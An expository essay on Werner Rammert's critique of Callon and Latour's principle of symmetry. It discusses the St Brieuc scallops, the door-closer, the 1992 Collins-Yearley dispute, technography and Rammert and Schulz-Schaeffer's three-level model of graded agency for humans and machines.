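# Werner Rammert on actor-network theory and Bruno Latour's principle of symmetry

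## The principle of symmetry and the question Rammert brings to it

Werner Rammert is a German sociologist of technology who taught at the Free University of Berlin in the 1990s and then for many years at the Technical University of Berlin. His books include *Technik aus soziologischer Perspektive* (Technology from a Sociological Perspective, 1993) and *Technik – Handeln – Wissen* (Technology, Action, Knowledge, 2007), and he edited *Können Maschinen handeln?* (Can Machines Act?, 2002) with the sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. He holds that a single action is often spread over several people, machines and programs. He developed this view in a long argument with actor-network theory, an approach developed by the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, among others. The theory explains science, technology and society by following the ties between people and things. Its most disputed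 rule is that the observer should describe both in the same terms. Rammert accepts this rule as a method but rejects the idea of agency that usually comes with it.

Rammert's question starts from the German formula that people act while machines merely function. In *Technik und Handeln*, the opening chapter of the 2002 volume, he and Schulz-Schaeffer say it sums up a long tradition that put technology in the realm of necessity and action in the realm of freedom. They doubt both halves of the formula. Biology, psychology and sociology have all found that people are less autonomous than they like to think, and much human behaviour is routine. Some machines also no longer run through a fixed sequence. When a driver presses the pedal in a car with an intelligent brake, an on-board computer interrupts the command and compares speed, weight and the grip of all four wheels within hundredths of a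 second. It then issues a different command to prevent a skid, so it is hard to say that the driver alone did the braking.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer ask when and how people ascribe features of action to something, and how one can identify the bearers of those features. They set aside the question of whether machines can act "at all", which they regard as metaphysical. Their German term is *Handlungsträgerschaft*, literally "the bearing of action" and usually translated as "agency". In *Relations That Constitute Technology and Media That Make a Difference* (1999), Rammert had already described agency as distributed between humans and non-humans, citing Latour, but added that only humans can experience this relation and reflect on it.

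### From true and false beliefs to fishermen and scallops

The principle of symmetry began as a rule about beliefs. In the 1970s David Bloor, a sociologist of knowledge at Edinburgh, demanded that true and false beliefs get the same kinds of explanation. In the nineteenth century, for example, Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet disputed whether life can arise spontaneously from lifeless matter. A historian who attributes Pouchet's view to prejudice and Pasteur's to the facts breaks Bloor's rule. If training, interests or institutions help to explain the loser's belief, the historian must look for their influence on the winner's belief too. Callon (1986) justifies the rule in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* on the grounds that words such as "truth" and "efficiency" describe somebody's success without explaining it.

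Bloor's rule compares people with people. Callon thought that the sociologists who followed it had not applied it far enough. They suspended judgement about nature while a scientific controversy lasted, but explained its outcome by classes, professions or norms, which they treated as undisputed. "For them Nature is uncertain but Society is not," he writes. Yet sociologists disagree about classes and norms at least as much as biologists disagree about larvae. Callon therefore extended the rule to what he called generalized symmetry, under which the observer describes the technical and social sides of a controversy in the same vocabulary and draws no line in advance between natural and social events. He allows that an infinite number of vocabularies would serve, and considers his own no more and no less valid than the rest.

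He tried it out on the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. In 1972, with stocks falling, scientists and fishermen's representatives met at Brest to discuss how to increase production. Three researchers had come back from Japan, where growers let scallop larvae attach themselves to collectors hung in the sea, protected them from predators, and later sowed the young shellfish on the sea bed. The question was whether the Breton species, *Pecten maximus*, would attach itself in the same way.

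Callon divides what followed into four moments, which can overlap:

- In *problematization*, the researchers defined everybody by reference to their own question. Fishermen who wanted a lasting income, colleagues who wanted knowledge and scallops that "wanted" to survive all had to pass through the research programme.
- *Interessement* means cutting the intended allies off from competing ties. Fine net bags kept starfish away from the larvae, and graphs of the shrinking stock worked on the fishermen's representatives.
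- *Enrolment* covers the bargaining. The larvae fixed themselves best where the tidal currents were weakest, so the researchers moved the collectors, and they compared materials for the larvae to settle on.
- In *mobilization*, a few came to stand for many. About a hundred larvae stood for all the scallops in the bay, a few delegates stood for the fishermen, and in November 1974 the three researchers spoke for both in a lecture hall at Brest.

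Callon calls the whole process translation. One party redefines what others are and want, moves them into its own project, and becomes their spokesman. Here the translation failed. In later years the collectors stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged up the young scallops the researchers had set aside in a protected part of the bay. Callon calls both events dissidence.

Callon's story is a good argument for keeping the larvae in the account. A sociologist who looked only at money, careers and fishing rights could not explain why the project ran into trouble, since the empty collectors did it at least as much damage as the raid. The story is a weaker argument for treating larvae and fishermen as the same kind of actor. Callon writes that the larvae refuse and negotiate, sometimes putting the verb in quotation marks and sometimes not. But the causes he reports for the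 empty collectors are water temperature, currents, predators and disease, which a biologist could list without suggesting that the larvae wanted anything. He uses the same vocabulary for the fishermen but explains their raid quite differently, by temptation and by a preference for a catch now over a reward later.

### What the door-closer shows

Latour argued for symmetry using a humble object, the automatic door-closer. He discussed it in *Mixing Humans with Non-Humans* (1988), which he published under the name of an invented sociologist, Jim Johnson. He returned to the example in *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), this time at a research centre in Paris where the closer had broken down one freezing February.

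Latour's method is a thought experiment. He works out what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do without it. He begins with the hinge. If the building had no door, anyone entering would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again. A hinged door needs only a light push. Latour calls this conversion of a large effort into a small one "delegation" or "translation". The builder has delegated the work of opening and resealing the wall to the hinge.

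But visitors leave doors open. The centre could try to train all of them, or it could hire a porter and have to discipline only one person instead of hundreds. But a porter costs money every day and, after two months of reliable service, may still fail to turn up the next morning. A strong spring costs little once installed, but it slams the door, and visitors have to learn to get through fast. A hydraulic piston is gentler because it stores some of the energy of each person who pushes the door and releases it slowly, but Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not get in unaided. Latour calls such demands on the user "prescription". At each stage somebody or something takes over part of a task, and everyone else has to do something different.

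Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Keeping the door closed is a task that a porter or a mechanism can perform.
2. The work that would fall to others in the absence of the mechanism is the measure of what the mechanism does.
3. Sociologists count this work as part of social life when a porter does it.
4. A description should not change its vocabulary just because a mechanism has taken over the same work.
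5. Therefore the door-closer belongs in the account of what happens at the door, in the same terms as the porter.

Latour calls anything that belongs in such an account an actant. He takes the word from semiotics, the study of signs and stories, and defines it as anything that acts. An "actor" is whatever a description presents as the source of an action.

The thought experiment supports only part of this. Without the door-closer, the corridor gets cold or somebody has to stand there to shut the door, and sociologists who forget this will misjudge why people behave as they do at doors. But a draught that happened to blow the door shut after every visitor would pass the same test. The comparison shows that the closer changes the outcome, but not whether it could have done otherwise or acted for a reason. The step from there to a common vocabulary depends on premise 4, which only restates generalized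 symmetry, so the door-closer illustrates the rule without proving it.

Someone at the centre had pinned up a note saying that the "groom" (a French trade name for the door closer) was on strike, and Latour defends the wording as an exact description. But he explains in an endnote that the piston had worked and the spring had not. That is a breakdown rather than a strike, which needs somebody who could work but holds back in order to get something. This objection would not trouble Latour much, because he says that his definition of an actant has no relation to the sociologist's distinction between an actor and mere behaviour. If so, we cannot infer from the closer's standing as an actant whether it acts in the sense that sociologists had in mind.

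Premise 2 also has a difficulty, because how much a device does depends on what one imagines in its place. The hinge does an enormous amount if the alternative is people demolishing a wall, but rather little if the alternative is a curtain. Latour concedes that the counterfactual method has dangers, credits the British sociologist Harry Collins with pointing them out, and says that he uses it here only to sketch a vocabulary. He adds that in actual research the analyst can usually find the instructions built into a device spelled out in manuals, training sessions or designers' plans.

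### The dispute of 1992

Collins had made his criticism with Steven Yearley in *Epistemological chicken* (1992). The title refers to the game in which children run across a road in front of traffic and the last to go wins. They argued that sociologists of science had been outdoing one another in the same way, with each school giving up one more certainty than the school before. They were arguing against both the reflexive sociologists, who applied their doubt to their own texts, and Callon and Latour. In *The Mangle of Practice*, Pickering therefore describes the quarrel as three-sided, with Steve Woolgar speaking for reflexivity.

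Collins and Yearley's objection to symmetry between people and things is mainly about evidence. Sociologists have some competence in finding out what fishermen and scientists do, but not in finding out what scallops do. They can believe the marine biologists, but that makes the biologists the authorities on nature again, a position that Bloor's programme was meant to question. Or they can study scallops themselves, which they will do badly. Either way, Collins and Yearley thought, the result is a fairly conventional story about science and technology in unusual language. They preferred to keep people at the centre and to explain what counts as a fact about scallops by what people do and agree on.

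Callon and Latour replied in the same volume with *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!* They argued that their critics could picture only a single line from nature to society, and so saw any step away from social explanation as a retreat to the scientists' version of nature. Callon and Latour thought the division between nature and society itself needed explaining. In their view, a symmetric vocabulary postpones the decision about who acts, which is settled before any case is examined if the vocabulary of action is reserved for people. They denied that a symmetric vocabulary credits things with intentions or reduces people to mechanisms.

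The reply deals well with the charge that actor-network theory gives minds to shellfish, but less well with the problem of evidence. Callon knows about the larvae only from the researchers' reports, which he quotes. In his defence, he does not treat those reports as final. He traces how a hundred larvae convinced the specialists and how empty collectors later made them doubt, and he labels the explanation of the failure as the researchers' interpretation. Callon can study how a claim about scallops gains and loses support without being able to check it, but this is not enough to declare, on a sociologist's authority, that the scallops themselves acted.

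Writing ten years later, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer separate two things that the dispute had treated as one. Their survey of positions on technology and action lists Callon and Latour's actants among descriptive concepts, which concern observable properties of any technology. It lists generalized symmetry among the conceptual strategies of researchers. Researchers can observe that the door closer keeps out the cold, but they decide whether to describe it in the terms they use for a porter.

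They also argue that extending agency to every technology is defensible only with a "weak" concept of action, restricted to bringing about changes, which leaves aside both intention and the ability to act otherwise. They accept Callon and Latour's best argument, that classical sociology decides in advance that only people act. But categories that compel the observer to treat artefacts as actors also decide the matter in advance, with the opposite result, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer suspect actor-network theory of doing this at least in part. They want concepts that leave open whether a given machine acts.

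## Symmetry as a method: what Rammert accepts and what he finds missing

To find out whether a machine takes part in an action, somebody has to watch it at work. Rammert calls this kind of fieldwork technography, and in *Technografie trifft Theorie* (Technography Meets Theory), Rammert (2007) describes it as a form of ethnography, in which researchers spend time in one place, take detailed notes and question informants. But technographers stay in their own society, in settings such as operating theatres, cockpits and control rooms, and they record what the devices do as well as what people do with them. They use video and computer logs as well as notebooks, and they look for breakdowns, since a fault can expose work that nobody notices when everything runs smoothly.

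Rammert gives technographers four rules, loosely modelled on Latour's rules of method from 1987 and on the work of the American sociologist Adele Clarke:

- *Follow the practices.* The researcher first records movements, materials and signs, and only afterwards decides whether to call any of it behaviour, action or intention.
- *Follow the things.* A device is an unfinished project. The researcher notes its resistance and its own activity as well as the ways people use it.
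- *Describe the relations.* What counts as technical or social, means or end, subject or object depends on how people connect things in practice, so the researcher does without prior definitions.
- *Describe the interactivities.* Meaning and order can arise between people and objects as well as between people, so actions, reactions, repetitions and interruptions all go into the record.

Surgery is one of his examples. An ordinary ethnographer would find two subcultures in the operating theatre, one around the surgeon and one around the anaesthetist. A technographer would add that the anaesthetist's main work is to connect the patient's body to injection pumps, monitors and a ventilator, and to adjust and watch over this arrangement. Breathing is normally a matter for biology, and it would be a matter for medical engineering if a machine took it over completely. During an operation, the body,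 the staff and the machines share the work of breathing, and Rammert thinks this makes it a matter for sociology.

### Aramis

Rammert's model case is Latour's study of Aramis, a failed project for an automatic railway in greater Paris. Driverless cars were to run on the existing tracks, couple into trains and uncouple, and take passengers to destinations they entered in an on-board computer.

In Rammert's retelling, neither a technical nor a social explanation of the failure is enough. An observer who separates technology from society would conclude either that the equipment did not work, which is a question for engineers, or that the parties could not reconcile their interests, which is a question for social scientists. But the design and its supporters kept changing together. The union wanted a driver on board. The manufacturer wanted mass sales and never became enthusiastic about the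 car. When the car grew to hold twenty passengers, new parties joined, but the ambitious engineers got bored and left. The test passengers, who now faced an anonymous crowd in a car without a driver, dropped out as well.

This is good support for the rule to follow things, because nobody could understand why the test passengers left unless they knew how many people the car held. But everyone who leaves or holds back in this story is a person or an organisation with a reason for doing so. The car matters because its size and lack of a driver gave them those reasons, and a researcher can report that without deciding whether the car acted.

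### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

Like actor-network theorists, Rammert also looks at a whole ensemble rather than at one person with a tool. He and Schulz-Schaeffer asked in 2002 who flies the tourists to Tenerife, and Rammert (2008) develops the example in *Where the action is*.

The actor could be one person, a crew, a scattered group who divide the work, or a company. The pilot is the obvious candidate, because the pilot knows the destination and bears responsibility. But the pilot depends on a co-pilot, a radio operator and controllers on the ground, and in some accidents their communication was critical to whether aircraft collided. The airline chose the route and departure time, and it needed more than 200 paying passengers for the flight to take place.

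Wings, rudders and engines are necessary too, but Rammert thinks that calling them agents explains little. The autopilot is different because, for most of the flight, its programs monitor and correct the aircraft's height, speed and direction, and the automatic landing system sometimes keeps the pilot from intervening. Rammert concludes that the unit of action is a hybrid constellation of people, machines and programs.

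This could look like wordplay, since "the engines fly the plane" is grammatically correct. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer admit that such sentences make no sense in isolation. They answer that observers can check who or what does which part, for example whether the pilot can still break off an automatic sequence and whether the software can correct a pilot's mistake. After a crash, investigators study the flight recorders, and courts divide responsibility among pilot, software, engines, ground maintenance and air traffic control, a much finer division than the usual choice between human and technical failure.

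The crash inquiries are good evidence that many parties contribute to one flight, but weaker evidence that the ensemble is the actor, because the courts separate the parties again to decide who is liable. It is also unclear where the ensemble ends. Rammert's list for the flight includes even reservation software and plans for infrastructure, and he gives no rule for stopping. He does recognize that any single action is cut from a longer stream. When teachers credit Descartes alone with "I think, therefore I am", they leave out the thinkers he read and the printers and professors who spread the sentence. Rammert considers this efficient for teaching but wrong for research, yet a researcher who studies a constellation also has to cut it out of something larger.

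In 2008 Rammert himself recommended the idea only for advanced technologies in established hybrid constellations. A year earlier he had remarked that a hand-operated ventilation bag may resist a beginner, but that this is hardly worth calling agency. Latour, who built his case on a door-closer, set no such threshold.

### One symmetry or two?

The disagreement about simple devices raises the question of what kind of symmetry each of them has in mind. Methodological symmetry is Callon's rule of describing people and things in a common vocabulary, taken only as a way of observing. Ontological symmetry is the claim that people and things do not differ in kind as actors. A researcher can follow the rule without believing the claim, just as a census taker can use the same form for landlords and tenants without thinking them alike.

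Rammert accepts symmetry as a methodological rule but rejects it as an ontological claim. He is less consistent about whether Latour makes that claim. In 2007 he writes that critics often wrongly accuse actor-network theory of denying ontological differences. In his view, the theory sets aside the boundary between people and things so that researchers can study how that boundary comes about. In 2008, without explaining the change, he writes that Latour "pleads for a methodological and ontological symmetry".

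For his 2008 verdict, Rammert cites Latour's article on the door-closer and the book *Reassembling the Social* (2005), but the book does not support it well. Latour denies there that actor-network theory sets up an "absurd" symmetry between humans and non-humans. He says being symmetric only means not imposing in advance a "spurious" asymmetry between intentional human action and a material world of causes. That is close to Rammert's 2007 account. But a purely methodological rule gives no grounds for calling the asymmetry spurious in advance, so Latour's wording leans towards a claim about the world even though he disowns one. Rammert's 2008 reading therefore has some basis, though his 2007 reading is better.

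Rammert's complaint in both papers is that Latour flattens the concept of agency. In 2007 Rammert illustrates it with Latour's example of a man with a revolver. The man wants revenge, the gun is made for killing with bullets, and together they produce something new, revenge by shooting. Latour attributes the shot to a hybrid of man and gun. Rammert grants that this describes the chain of events in more detail than "a man used a tool". But if the hybrid is the only actor, the researcher can no longer say how differently the man and the gun contributed, which would be a loss whatever Latour's ontology turned out to be.

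Rammert's own symmetry also goes beyond method. In *Technik in Aktion* (Technology in Action), Rammert (2003) gives two reasons for abandoning the division between technology and society. The first, which he calls epistemological, is that the boundary is blurring and separate perspectives are poorly suited to mixtures of the two. The second, which he calls ontological, is that technical objects have really changed, and now do more by themselves and in interaction with people. He adds that he is not claiming that technical agents act as people do. But his case for a shared vocabulary depends partly on facts about the machines, and it would be weaker if the only technical objects were simple tools such as hammers, whereas Latour's rule would still apply unchanged.

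Rammert treats Callon and Latour as partners in debate. He borrows from Latour's rules, defends actor-network theory against a common misreading and calls Latour's approach the most ambitious of its kind. He prefers to speak of an actor-network "methodology", and cites Latour's dialogue with a doctoral student to show that it is not a theory in the usual sense. He then says where he thinks it goes wrong. He conducts the debate through Callon's and Latour's publications. His acknowledgements in the 2007 and 2008 papers thank colleagues such as Cornelius Schubert, but do not mention either of them.

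### Does the vocabulary decide the result?

One of Rammert's objections, from 2002, is based on a classification of positions on technical agency. He and Schulz-Schaeffer sort these positions by three questions.

Agency can be understood as something people ascribe to a device or as something the device observably does. The American researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people criticise a computer more gently when they give their verdict to that computer than when they give it to another. This finding concerns what people ascribe to devices, whereas the German sociologist Hans Linde treated devices themselves as solidified patterns of action.

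Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer call a position "descriptive" if researchers find agency in the field and "normative", in a non-moral sense, if they bring it about. Researchers can bring agency about by building a machine for the purpose or by choosing their words. The computer scientist John McCarthy, for example, proposed describing complex systems as if they had beliefs and goals.

Under this position, any device can be an actant, not only advanced ones. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch asked the narrower question of how far machines can imitate human action.

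Together the three questions give eight fields:

| | Agency as ascription | Agency as a property of the device |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive, any technology | 1. Reeves and Nass's experiments | 2. Linde's patterns of action; Callon and Latour's actants |
| Descriptive, advanced technology | 3. Chat programs that users treat as human partners | 4. Collins and Kusch on machine imitation |
| Normative, any technology | 5. Callon and Latour's generalized symmetry | 6. Empty: hardly any engineer sees every working device as an actor |
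| Normative, advanced technology | 7. McCarthy's vocabulary of beliefs and goals | 8. Robots and software agents built to act |

Callon and Latour appear twice, in field 2 for their actants and in field 5 for generalized symmetry. This matters because, as Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer point out, conceptual decisions come before descriptions and can shape them. If the rule in field 5 already requires researchers to treat devices as actors, then reporting an actant in field 2 is not a discovery.

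Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer acknowledge that Callon and Latour mean to make the agency of things observable, not to decree it. But they say that in Callon and Latour's case studies, the theory sometimes seems to have forced the result. They find the same fault in Collins, but in the opposite direction. Collins and Kusch define action as intended behaviour and assume that machines "can merely behave". They conclude that machines can imitate only those human actions that people always carry out in the same way. They can still discover which actions those are, but their premises have already ruled out that a machine can act.

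Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer refer to an earlier book by Schulz-Schaeffer to support their charge against actor-network theory, rather than working through a case study. Callon's study of the scallops of St Brieuc can be used to test the charge. If a symmetric vocabulary postpones the decision about who acts, as Callon and Latour told Collins and Yearley, some possible observation should have led Callon to decide that the scallop larvae did not act. But he would have called them enrolled if they had attached themselves to the collectors year after year, and he called them dissidents when they stopped, so they count as actors either way. Only a thing that makes no difference to anything could fail to be an actant, and a case study would have no reason to include it.

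So the reply does not answer this objection. Callon and Latour could concede, without losing much, that they attach the label "actant" before they start. They could still say that their findings are about who became allied with whom and how the alliance broke down, which Callon could not have known in advance. But then they cannot use the case studies as evidence that things act.

### The twinkling eye

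In 2008, Rammert also raised an objection about meaning. He thinks Latour succeeds very well in bringing neglected things back into sociology, but says that the semiotics of actants "cultivate a certain blindness towards observable actions and interactions" and underrate how people make sense of them. In these semiotics, whatever can be the subject of a sentence can be an actant. "The eye twinkled" meets that condition whether its owner is flirting or has a nervous tic, and one has to watch what happens next to tell which.

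Rammert takes this idea from pragmatism, an American school of philosophy, and above all from George Herbert Mead, who explained the meaning of gestures by the way people respond to one another. Rammert argues that a single act has no settled meaning and that the observer needs a sequence of three:

1. One person's eye twinkles, the other twinkles back, and the first twinkles again and laughs. The two are flirting.
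2. One person's eye twinkles, the other twinkles back, and the first looks away. The twinkle still means flirting, but the first person is not interested.
3. One person's eye twinkles, the other looks away in embarrassment, and the first looks away too. Rammert takes the twinkle for a nervous complaint that the other person does not want to draw attention to.

The last reading is uncertain, because the same three moves would also fit a flirtation that the other person turns down. A longer sequence, or some knowledge of the two people, might settle it. But the opening move is the same in all three cases, so a researcher who recorded only that move could not tell them apart.

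Rammert extends the approach to things. A blinking sign on a computer screen may be a fault, a routine prompt to go on writing or a trace of spy software, and here too, which one it is depends on what follows. He calls exchanges between people and objects "interactivity", exchanges between people "interaction", and exchanges among technical objects "intra-activity". Mead had already applied his theory to physical objects. In Rammert's summary, children first learn to take the role of a mother or sister in play. They then take the role of objects in the same way, and so learn to distinguish their own bodies from other things and moving objects from living ones.

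How much there is to observe depends on the object. A hammer is a tool in somebody's hand, and a programmable machine needs instructions. Rammert speaks of an interactive relation in the full sense only when the object can depart from what the user expects. He includes software agents that form a model of their user and change their behaviour accordingly, but not Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, an early program that played a psychotherapist by fitting the user's key words into prepared questions.

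Mead's approach restores the meaning that Rammert finds missing from actor-network theory, but it also brings back a difference between people and things. In a flirtation, both people interpret what the other does, whereas a child who takes the role of a stone does the interpreting for both. A program that adapts to its user does more than a stone, but an observer watching the sequence of acts couldn't tell whether it is interpreting the user or only behaving in ways the user can interpret.

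## Levels of agency in place of a flat concept

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's main objection to actor-network theory in 2002 is that it cannot express the difference between a door-closer and a program that adapts to its user. If acting means only bringing about a change, then a speed bump acts, and so does a program that could have responded in another way. This concept of agency is flat because it has a single level, which includes anything that makes a difference. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer call Callon and Latour's common vocabulary overgeneralised because it does not separate causing a change from being able to act otherwise. Researchers who use it therefore cannot ask whether robots and software agents bring anything new.

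They also find Collins and Kusch's distinction too coarse, since it leaves nothing between fixed routines and actions that one can understand only through their meaning. They propose graded agency, which has three levels, each with a range of degrees. Rammert kept the idea in later work, and one heading in a 2007 paper reads, in translation, "gradations instead of acting or not acting".

### The three levels

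For any piece of behaviour, the researcher asks which of these descriptions fits:

1. *Causality.* The behaviour brings about a change.
2. *Contingency.* It brings about a change, and whoever or whatever produced it could have behaved otherwise.
3. *Intentionality.* Both conditions hold, and intentional vocabulary, meaning words such as "belief", "goal" and "intention", serves to steer the behaviour, to interpret it, or both.

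Each level adds a condition to the one below. The note saying that Latour's door-closer was on strike described it in intentional terms, but the closer still does not reach the third level, because a broken closer could not have done anything else.

Being able to act otherwise has two sides. The first is responding to new circumstances. A ticket machine that nobody had converted to the euro in 2002 could not do this, and either carried on as before or stopped. The second is varying one's own behaviour so that others cannot easily predict it. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's example is the shooting game *Counter-Strike*, whose players at the time could hardly tell whether an opponent was a person or a program.

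Within each level the degrees run from low to high:

| Level | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | A brief disturbance | A lasting reorganisation of what people and things do together |
| Contingency | A choice between a few given alternatives | Producing new alternatives to choose from |
| Intentionality | Others ascribe simple dispositions | Complex intentional vocabulary steers and coordinates the behaviour |

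On the first level, the degree of agency depends on how hard the change is to reverse. On the second, the bottom includes both officials who follow a set procedure and programs with simple if-else branches, and the top includes both individuals who shape their own lives and programs that learn. On the third, a criminal trial is an extreme case of ascription. The court decides what the defendant intended, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer remark that its decision is better evidence of the court's agency than of the defendant's.

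A speed bump makes drivers slow down, and a heavy weight on a hotel key reinforces the manager's request to leave the key at the desk. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer place both of these examples from Latour on the first level, alongside the door-closer, without grading them further. By their own criterion, the speed bump should get a high degree, since it slows every car for years, whereas anyone with pliers can take the weight off a key. But it stays on the first level because it slows even an ambulance, which a police officer could wave through.

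### What they took from Giddens

The three criteria come from Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist who wrote about how action and social structure produce each other. In his account, people who act make a difference to a state of affairs or a course of events, could have acted differently at any stage, and can normally explain what they are doing if asked.

Giddens meant these as aspects of a single concept of action, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer admit that turning them into levels goes against his intention. They think his version runs into difficulties because he also denies that action must always be intentional. They argue that the difficulties disappear if not every aspect is relevant in every situation where behaviour counts as action.

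Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer change Giddens's criteria as well as their arrangement. As Jungmann (2019) explains in *Die Praxis kollektiven Handelns*, agency for Giddens is a causal intervention by a body, which seems to leave out software. For the third criterion, Giddens asked whether actors can explain themselves, which the actors have to do. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer instead ask whether intentional vocabulary steers or interprets the behaviour, and a thing can meet the second half of that condition through what other people say about it.

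### The clerk and the cash machine

Their main example is a bank around 2002. A customer wants cash, and either a clerk or a machine counts out and hands over the notes. Who or what does this makes no difference to the payment itself. With transfers, customers usually cannot see how much of the work clerks do and how much computers do, and they rarely care. Both the clerk and the machine are therefore on the first level. The clerk could do more, but a routine payment does not require it. In 2003 Rammert added that the payment is part of a social action either way, so it remains a matter for sociologists even when the machine takes over.

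Then the customer changes their mind and asks for a smaller sum, all in small notes. Customers expect a clerk to manage this, but the machine of 2002 went on with its program. The clerk is now on the second level of agency, while the machine is still on the first.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer end the comparison there, but it can be extended to Giddens's third criterion. If the clerk refuses to pay in small notes and the customer asks why, the clerk can answer that only a few are left and that shopkeepers will need them in the afternoon. A machine may display a message that an amount is unavailable, but this only indicates a condition. Its program does not weigh the needs of shopkeepers. The machine has already failed the test for the second level, even though customers may say that it "wants" their card.

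The BDI ("belief, desire, intention") agents that AI researchers were building in the same period did better. Such a program keeps a goal until it has reached the goal or found it unreachable, and keeps a commitment until it has met the commitment or the other party has released it. It can also pass on its goals to other programs or to people. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer conclude that these agents really are capable of intentional action, at least in the sense that they control and communicate their own behaviour in intentional terms. They add that this works only within narrow and largely predefined areas.

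These grades can change as machines change. In 2008 Rammert described cash machines that checked the customer's identity and credit, varied the number of notes and signalled misuse. He took this as a sign that machines may have a higher level of agency than people usually notice. A machine that offers small notes as an option can meet the changed request, which puts it near the bottom of the second level.

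People, meanwhile, often act at a lower level of agency than they are capable of. Rammert says that only five percent of what people do involves reflected intentions. The paper gives no count to support this figure, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that much of what people do is routine.

### Same test, different results

The model is symmetrical in its procedure and leaves the results open. Researchers apply the same three criteria to every entity, and the situation determines which level is relevant. When people judge a human being only by the effect of an action, as in a routine payment, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer see no reason to set a higher standard for a machine. If people expect flexibility or reasons, the higher standard applies to both. No level is defined by reference to human beings, so none is reserved for them in advance, although it may turn out that only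 human beings reach a certain degree of a given level.

The graded model allows for a negative finding, which Callon's vocabulary did not. The scallop larvae of St Brieuc still reach the first level, as almost anything does, but a researcher would need evidence to put them on the second and might not find any.

The test for the second level is less clear than it looks. If choosing between if-else branches is enough for the lowest degree, then the cash machine of 2002 already met the test, since it paid out when the customer entered the right code and refused when the code was wrong. Yet the bank example places that machine on the first level. The two gradings are compatible only if "otherwise" means differently in the respect that matters at the moment, in this case the smaller sum.

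The meaning of "could have" is also open to question. An ordinary program that starts from the same state and receives the same input will do the same thing again. In 2003 Rammert conceded that computer programs remain algorithms by definition, but argued that nesting them and linking them loosely gives them more room to vary. It is reasonable to call this "contingency", as long as it is not mistaken for free will. The word then covers how flexibly something responds and how hard it is to predict, and researchers can study both qualities in clerks and in machines.

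### A separate scale for technical objects

In 2008 Rammert set out a second scale alongside the three levels. It has five steps and applies only to technical objects:

| Step | What the object does | Rammert's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Moves only when something outside moves it | Hammer, punched card |
| Semi-active | Carries out one aspect of its work by itself | Machine tool, record player |
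| Reactive | Adjusts through feedback loops | Adaptive heating system |
| Proactive | Runs programs that start by themselves | Car stabilisation, help agent |
| Cooperative | Coordinates its own distributed parts | Mobile robots, smart home |

A brake can be on any of the steps, depending on its equipment. A simple mechanical brake is passive, one with a small motor is semi-active, and one with a feedback instrument is reactive. The brakes on high-speed trains of the time were proactive, because they monitored the train and its surroundings and started braking by themselves. If the brakes on different wheels also communicate, the system is cooperative.

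An earlier version, from 2003, had a different top step, for "transactive" systems, which reflect on and change their own ends and means. Rammert wrote that only human teams had reached this step so far. He illustrated the lower steps with drills, from a hand drill to an imagined tunnelling system that finds its own way through the rock.

Rammert says that talk of agency yields no new insights at the first two or even three steps, where the mechanical vocabulary of operations and movements is enough. This seems to contradict the 2002 text, which puts speed bumps and key weights on the first level of agency. But the two statements are compatible, because it can be true that a hammer has agency in the weak sense and still be pointless to say so. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer made a similar point in 2002, when they called it rather pointless to credit devices as simple as thermostats with beliefs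 and goals.

In 2002 the relevant level of agency depended on the situation, whereas in 2008 whether Rammert speaks of agency at all depends on the equipment. If mechanical vocabulary is enough for a simple machine that counts out notes, then under the principle of symmetry it should presumably also be enough for a clerk who counts them without thinking. Rammert does not draw this conclusion, and the problem does not come up in his scale because it covers only technical objects.

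### Objections to the model

A familiar complaint in German action theory is that taking deliberate, intentional action as the model means treating everything else as a deficient form of it. The three levels are open to this complaint because their criteria come from a theory of human conduct. In *Verhalten Handeln Interagieren* (2016), the German sociologist Stefan Hirschauer also distinguishes levels of activity, but he gives up the idea that action, as opposed to mere behaviour, sets humans apart.

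Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer reply with a history of how people came to count as actors. In their view, people once ascribed full agency to gods and their earthly representatives. Gods were thought to bring things about, reward or punish as they saw fit, and have intentions no one could fathom, as in the Reformation's teaching on salvation and damnation. Ordinary individuals gained the status of actors later, as knowledge spread, markets grew and rulers came to govern in the people's name. The law also extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies.

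This shows that the highest level is not tied to human biology, but not that the standard is neutral, because the model has no level for abilities that machines have and people lack. An intelligent brake can check all four wheels faster than any driver, but that speed does not raise its level.

Another objection is that the third level seems to mix what a system does with what people ascribe to it. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer anticipate part of this. They reject the view that humans and machines differ because machines act only figuratively, through ascription, since they think ascription constitutes human action too. They cite the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who argued in 1940 that motives are words people use to interpret conduct, and that these words vary between periods and societies. Even guilt depends on changing rules. German criminal law has accepted only since a reform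 in the 1970s that a mental illness without an organic cause can make someone incapable of guilt. For Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, a property is an ascription that has become so conventional that hardly anyone notices it is one.

Their answer works against those who think that only machines depend on ascription. But they do not consider a further objection, that the scale of degrees combines two different things, ascription and intentional steering. Users of ELIZA, the program that played a psychotherapist, treated it as a partner who understood them, although it had no working goals. A BDI agent deep inside a logistics system may run entirely on goals and commitments without anyone noticing. A single scale from low to high cannot show this difference, so the model would be clearer with a separate scale for each.

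Because of this ambiguity, some later German accounts of the model report that technology has so far reached only the first two levels, despite what Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer wrote about BDI agents. The 2008 paper makes this reading easier, because Rammert writes there that the third level remains the domain of human action as long as people define intentionality as something only conscious humans have. He then argues against that definition.

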